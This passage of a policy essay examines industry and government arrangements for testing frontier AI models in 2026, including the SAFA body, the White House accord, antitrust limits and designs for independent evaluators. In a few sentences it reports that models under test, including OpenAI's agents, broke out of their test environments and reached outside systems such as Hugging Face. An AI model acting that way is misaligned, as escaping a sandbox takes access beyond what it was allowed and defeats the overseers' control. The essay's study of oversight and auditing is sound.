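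The companies kept working on SAFA after the executive order stalled, which suggests they weren't acting only to avoid a law. They had other reasons to act. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Still, the White House had asked the three companies to agree first, and they had originally wanted federal oversight. SAFA is therefore partly a response to the government, though the government would have no role in running it.

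### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft is not listed, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the White House that day.

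The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
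2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The reported terms include no other shared activity and no common fund, laboratory or staff. Each company pays for its own controls and finds its own auditor. The accord has more participants than SAFA, since Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but its participants would build much less together.

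Like the 2023 commitments, the third layer has companies promise an independent audit without settling who decides whether the auditor is independent and competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but she is right that "independent" means little without such a rule. SAFA could close part of the gap by certifying auditors, but the certifier would then be a body founded by three of the audited companies, which is not much of an improvement unless outsiders control the certification.

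Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties but does not rule out future laws. Basu reports that Amodei considered the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event were delighted with the White House's approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*.

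The accord needed the government to bring the companies together. It is hard to imagine Musk and Brockman signing the same document without a president in the room, given how long Musk and OpenAI have been fighting. But the government put little pressure on the companies to keep their promises. Banks and brokers agreed on a single depository partly because they believed Congress might otherwise pass a law, but few executives who heard Trump on September 29 can have left expecting strict regulation soon.

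### Are companies faster and better informed?

The first argument for leaving shared testing to companies is that they know the systems best. They have the models, the engineers who trained them and the logs of what went wrong. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. An official who has never run such a test may well ban the wrong thing when writing rules for it. Companies can also change a standard in weeks. The insurers' crash laboratory has long had the same advantage of speed over NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

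AI companies have a weaker record. The Forum and AISI both started in 2023. Within about a year, AISI had hired its first team of specialists and released Inspect. The Forum's members had far more money and expertise to draw on and could have built a testing centre at any time, but they instead produced reports, a confidential exchange and a small fund.

Companies had less reason to build a shared testing facility once governments were offering free tests. Each company also spends money on testing its own models, so it would be unfair to judge them only by joint projects. But a lack of knowledge does not easily explain the slow start. Companies have cooperated fastest on things that help them sell products, such as speed benchmarks for chips and probably Nvidia's software for agents, and more slowly on tests that might delay a launch.

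In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, doubts that self-regulation is enough and stresses the need to make sure that AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. Even well-meaning executives have trouble doing this by themselves. As an invented example, suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $500 million in lost sales and prevent $2 billion in expected harm, $100 million of which would fall on the company. The public would want the test, but the company would lose $400 million by running it. Better information wouldn't change the company's decision, because it might already know all of these numbers.

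### Would common standards burden smaller rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to his biggest competitors deciding who writes them. Gomez has an obvious interest in saying this, but his complaint may still be valid, and antitrust lawyers have heard the same one about many industries.

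The simplest problem is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a full set of tests and audits costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $50 million. SAFA could avoid this by assessing only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. A shared laboratory might even help smaller developers by giving them access to tests they couldn't build alone.

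Rules can also favour one way of doing business. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after an incident. Google can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot. The rule might be justified, since being unable to recall a dangerous model is a disadvantage of open release. A neutral body would still have to weigh that disadvantage against the benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders study the model, but the three companies planning SAFA mostly sell access to closed models.

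Meta's expected absence from the first round is some evidence against the cartel charge. If SAFA's founders mainly wanted to burden competitors, they would be unlikely to start by assessing themselves and leaving out one of their richest competitors. The bigger danger may come later, if governments or large customers start to require SAFA's approval, because companies that had no part in writing its standards would then have to meet them.

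### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law does not stop competitors from working together on safety, but it limits what they can agree on. The 1984 act that helped SEMATECH also reduces the legal risk of joint research on evaluations. The risks grow as companies move from sharing test methods to controlling what anyone sells:

| What AI companies might agree on | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
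| Common test methods or forms for reporting incidents | low |
| A jointly owned testing laboratory | low, if it doesn't exclude rivals unfairly or spread commercial secrets |
| Certifying auditors, or deciding which models need tests | moderate, depending on how fair and open the process is |
| Refusing to supply a developer that fails a test | high, because it may be an illegal boycott |
| Delaying their own models together | high |
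| Setting prices or dividing up customers | illegal |

The moderate risk in the third row comes from a long history of companies using safety standards against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a maker of plastic conduit could sue. In an earlier case, *Hydrolevel*, it held an engineers' society responsible after volunteers from a competing company helped make a boiler safety device look dangerous.

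Standards organisations have had the 1984 act's protections since 2004. To qualify, an organisation needs an open process, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A SAFA controlled by three companies might not meet those conditions, and even if it did, the law would protect only the organisation, not the companies taking part. The conditions give the founders a reason to let in Cohere, Meta and the open-model developers early.

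A joint slowdown is the most difficult case under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to hold back their models would be making nearly the same claim. They could point out that a temporary pause after a specific test result is narrower than a ban on price competition, but they would be taking a large legal risk. They could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object, though a favourable answer wouldn't prevent a private competitor from suing.

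FINRA's model differs because the SEC supervises it. For much of its history the New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal price fixing. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. Hassabis's version of the standards body, with federal oversight and the ability to coordinate a slowdown, could have had similar protection if Congress had written it into law. SAFA would have no public supervisor. Its founders can probably agree on how to test models without the government's help, but they would probably need that help to agree on when to stop releasing them.

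## Designs for a jointly run testing system

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised that each will hire its own outside auditor by December 31, 2026, a date they agreed on with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also plan to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Several proposals would divide testing between government and industry in other ways, and most of them try to stop a company from choosing its own evaluator.

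### When the tested company pays

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own evaluations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid an agency to rate how safe the bonds were. Investors relied on these ratings, but a strict agency risked losing the banks' business to a more lenient competitor. Many top-rated bonds later lost much of their value. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, add that the agencies were legally protected from liability for wrong ratings and had no formal government oversight. The lack of penalties for lenient ratings was therefore part of the problem, along with payment by the banks.

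An AI tester could also be tempted to go easy on the companies that pay it. Suppose it charges $2 million per test and a company releases four models a year. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a harsh report could cost the tester $8 million a year if the company then switches to another tester.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. The signatories ask that AI companies not own or govern these testers, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The rule about other business is a response to cases like Enron's. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company in consulting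 fees and overlooked signs of fraud. But under these three rules, a dissatisfied company could still hire a different tester next time. To solve this problem, either someone other than the company has to choose the tester, or someone has to punish testers who are too lenient.

### Five designs

- A split system. In July 2026 Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom had been senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST, proposed separating three jobs: writing safety specifications, building test equipment and testing models.
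- A clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.
- A national laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research centre that an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department.
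- A pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the testers.
- A regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, want governments to make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators.

| | Split system | Clearinghouse | National laboratory | Pooled fund | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | companies for equipment, others for specifications | companies that opt in | taxpayers | companies, perhaps with donors | companies; taxpayers for supervision |
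| Who writes the tests? | independent testers, following neutral specifications | presumably the auditors, under minimum standards | the laboratory | testers, using methods the fund approves | private regulators, to meet government goals |
| Who owns the equipment? | a shared engineering body | presumably the auditors | the laboratory or a cloud provider | presumably the testers | private regulators |
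| Who runs the tests? | public-interest institutions | auditors whom the clearinghouse assigns | the laboratory's staff | testers whom the fund chooses | a licensed firm that the company chooses |
| Who guarantees access? | companies, by long-term contract | companies that opt in | nobody | companies, by agreement | the law |
| What if a company refuses? | it breaks its contract, if it signed one | it stays outside the system | nothing | bad publicity at most | it breaks the law |

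### Somebody else picks the tester

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be $10–50 million a year for a leading company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Five such companies would provide $50–250 million a year. AISI, the British government's testing centre, has roughly $80 million, so the fund could pay for serious work. The fund would grow automatically with the companies' investment. But a company that rents its chips usually records the rent as a running cost instead of capital spending, so it might contribute very little.

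An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as a tester. It would move testers to a different company after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies, so that they don't become too close to one customer. Testers could also report interference through a protected channel.

The fund removes the financial tie between a company and its tester, but it still depends on the companies' contributions. If they can stop contributing whenever they like, the fund's managers have a reason to avoid testers who annoy the companies. Koivula and Tlaie point to the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but the companies' association took over that fund in 2025.

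The clearinghouse design would use a federal body instead of the fund. The Federation of American Scientists thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the testing under direct government oversight. Companies that opt in would pay fees, which would also help new auditing firms enter the market. New firms matter because assigning auditors neutrally achieves little if only two or three firms can do the job.

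NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, a US government summary of public comments, includes among its ideas for AI a board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron and other scandals, to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and discipline them, according to the Cato Institute. But American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors still have a reason to be lenient, even though such a board can punish them for it.

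Since 1991, South Korea's financial regulator has been able to assign an auditor to a company it considers a problem, such as one that is in financial distress or has broken accounting rules, according to *The PCAOB as Third-Party Payer* (2019). An opt-in clearinghouse, by contrast, would probably attract the companies with the least to hide and miss those that most need a strict auditor. Large customers could reduce this problem by refusing to buy from companies that stay out.

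### Keeping company money away from the rules

Nguyen and colleagues object to AI companies paying for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, but not to industry money in general. Companies would instead pay for shared test equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons, the non-profit behind the AILuminate chatbot benchmark. All testers could use this equipment, so their results would be comparable. Companies could also lend engineers to build it.

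Institutions that serve the public interest would be responsible for the tests themselves. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, which has experience with classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. These institutions would coordinate the testers who already work in governments, universities and non-profits.

Each company would promise money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement lasting several years, so it could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. This would fix the main weakness of the pooled fund, at least until the agreement comes up for renewal, but companies could still refuse to sign. Hassabis's proposed standards body, which Nguyen and colleagues take as their starting point, would begin with voluntary reviews and later make them a condition of releasing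 a model in the United States.

The equipment and the rules may be hard to separate completely. If the shared equipment handles short chatbot tests well and long hacking tests badly, testers will tend to run the short ones, whatever the specifications require. MLCommons' members include AI companies, so someone independent would need a say in what it builds. Funding for the specifications also needs to come from outside the industry. Governments and foundations are the obvious sources, but some of the biggest donors in the field, such as Eric Schmidt, made their fortunes in technology companies.

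Nguyen and colleagues also want to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a model may change soon after a test. That is sensible for AI, but certifying management systems made no measurable difference in the chemical industry, so testers would still have to check what the models can do.

### Oversight from licensed private firms

In a regulatory market, companies keep paying and choosing their regulators, much as banks chose their rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to punish leniency. They give the example of tests for whether a model would help terrorists make biological weapons:

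1. The government announces a date by which developers of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed testing firm.
2. A panel of experts sets the standard for a licence. At first it might be a general principle, that the firm's testing "warrants high confidence" that attackers can't get dangerous help from the model.
3. Testing firms apply, and the panel judges their methods. Existing non-profits such as METR might apply, or new companies might raise money from investors.
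4. Each developer chooses a licensed firm and can switch to another. The firms compete on cost and convenience, since all of them have to meet the same safety standard.
5. The panel keeps checking the firms' results and makes the standard more specific as it learns. A firm that falls short can lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't hire enough engineers to keep up with AI and aren't good at inventing new testing technology. A market of private regulators, they say, would attract private investment to that work while elected governments still set the goals. Officials would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

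Those numbers suit ordinary uses of AI, such as bank lending, much better than frontier models. If ten regulators share 1,000 customers, losing one customer costs a regulator about 1 percent of its business. If three regulators share six frontier developers, each has two customers, and losing one could halve its income. The government would also hesitate to take away a licence if that removed a third of the country's testing capacity. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail when only two or three companies build a kind of AI. They hope regulators can grow by working in many countries, but most of the frontier developers in those countries would still be the same few companies.

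Results are also hard to measure. A government can judge the regulators of self-driving cars by how many accidents their customers have, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which testers were careless. The expert panel would therefore have to judge the tests themselves, which requires much of the expertise the government was assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials would need more technical staff and secure funding. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning, because the American aviation regulator had too little money to supervise work it had delegated.

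Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version in which developers who opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. This gives companies a strong reason to join, but victims might be unable to sue if a lenient body certified a careless developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people, and legal protection in exchange for weak tests would be a clear example.

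### A laboratory for the Commerce Department

A national laboratory would take no industry funding. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which a university, company or non-profit runs under a long-term agreement with a government agency. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed by the California Institute of Technology, is one example.

The laboratory's main advantage over expanding the department's existing testing centre is in hiring. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the pay limit for most government employees, and pay senior researchers five times the limit or more. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let its researchers publish their work. The existing centre would help to supervise it.

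The proposed prototype, with dozens of staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the existing centre's $10 million budget. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar centre with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The laboratory would need millions of dollars a year for computing, but it wouldn't have to train frontier models, which can cost hundreds of millions each.

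Public money would remove the credit-rating problem, but the laboratory would still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, as the existing centre does. It could also face political pressure because it is supposed to promote American AI exports. The outside operator would give it some protection from day-to-day interference, but Congress and the department would control its budget.

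### Which tests need a government?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a memo that suggests why no single design fits all tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, first consider who is able to develop a test, given the expertise, money, model access and security clearances it needs. They then consider which of those organisations should do it, given how quickly they can work and how independent they are. Their examples lead to different answers:

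| What the test measures | What developing it requires | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | deep access to the model and possibly classified information | government testing centres |
| Whether unclassified information from a model helps people make biological weapons | biologists, but little special access | outside groups with public funding, perhaps also AI companies |
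| Whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks, judging only from its answers | security experts, but little special access | outside groups with public funding, perhaps also AI companies |

AI companies appear in the table despite their conflict of interest because they have the most expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues would let them develop tests that outsiders can verify. Who wrote a test matters less if a government scientist can run it on a model with known abilities and see whether it detects them.

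The memo also warns against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much testing for biological dangers can use unclassified tasks, such as helping a user fix a failed experiment. But large-scale private work with the most sensitive material is difficult and sometimes impossible. A clearinghouse or a pooled fund could therefore cover the second and third rows but would need a government partner for the first.

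Nguyen and colleagues disagree with the memo on the first row. They want a small group inside the intelligence agencies to share what it knows with testers, but they don't want the government to write the tests. They would also decide in advance which results are public, which only the company sees and which are classified, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. Their approach could work if some testers have security clearances. Otherwise a tester might be unable to tell whether a model's weapon design would work.

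The American government's June 2026 executive order calls for a classified test for cyberattacks, which is more secretive than the memo's example suggests.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic has asked Congress to make testing compulsory. In June 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. At the same time, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. It would also let the government block or delay a dangerous release. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

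In November Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could stop risky training as well as releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

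Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". The term usually refers to a regulator serving the industry it regulates, but the worry here is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't. If the November plan keeps the June thresholds, small start-ups would be exempt, which weakens the charge. The waiting period would also hurt companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, more than those trying to catch up.

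Anthropic could still benefit. A competitor that grows past the threshold would suddenly face costs that Anthropic had already learned to manage, and Anthropic's engineers would be well placed to influence the tests. But the same objection applies to a voluntary body run by the leading companies, such as SAFA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The split system addresses this objection better than a promise not to regulate would, because companies could neither fund nor write the specifications.

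A law that requires testing but lets companies choose their evaluators creates a larger market with the same conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in June also left much of the question of how to measure risks and who would assess the models to policymakers. The framework was much more specific about overriding state laws.

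### What could start without a new law

The pooled fund could start as soon as a few companies sign an agreement. Much of the split system could also start this way, since MLCommons already exists and companies can promise access by contract. Its classified part would need the intelligence agencies' cooperation, and only a law could make testing a general condition of release.

The Commerce Department could set up the laboratory under existing procurement rules, but Congress would have to fund it every year. Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up. If the department announced the laboratory in January 2027, it would probably open in mid-2028, after developers had released several more generations of models.

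The federal clearinghouse, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes it, needs legislation from Congress. In the meantime, a private body could accredit auditors and assign them to companies that agree, though it couldn't discipline auditors who work outside its system. Regulatory markets need both a law that makes companies buy the service and a public body that issues licences. Ball's proposal for legal protection and Amodei's for compulsory tests also require legislation.

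Congress may legislate on independent verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a bipartisan draft bill that relies on it, and says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also moving towards it. Fathom campaigns for this approach, so it may be too optimistic about the bill's chances of passing.

Existing laws provide parts of a jointly run testing system. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies a role in verifying those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act says that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models should give external evaluators free access, according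 to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A pooled fund could pay testers to use that access without waiting for the US federal government to act.
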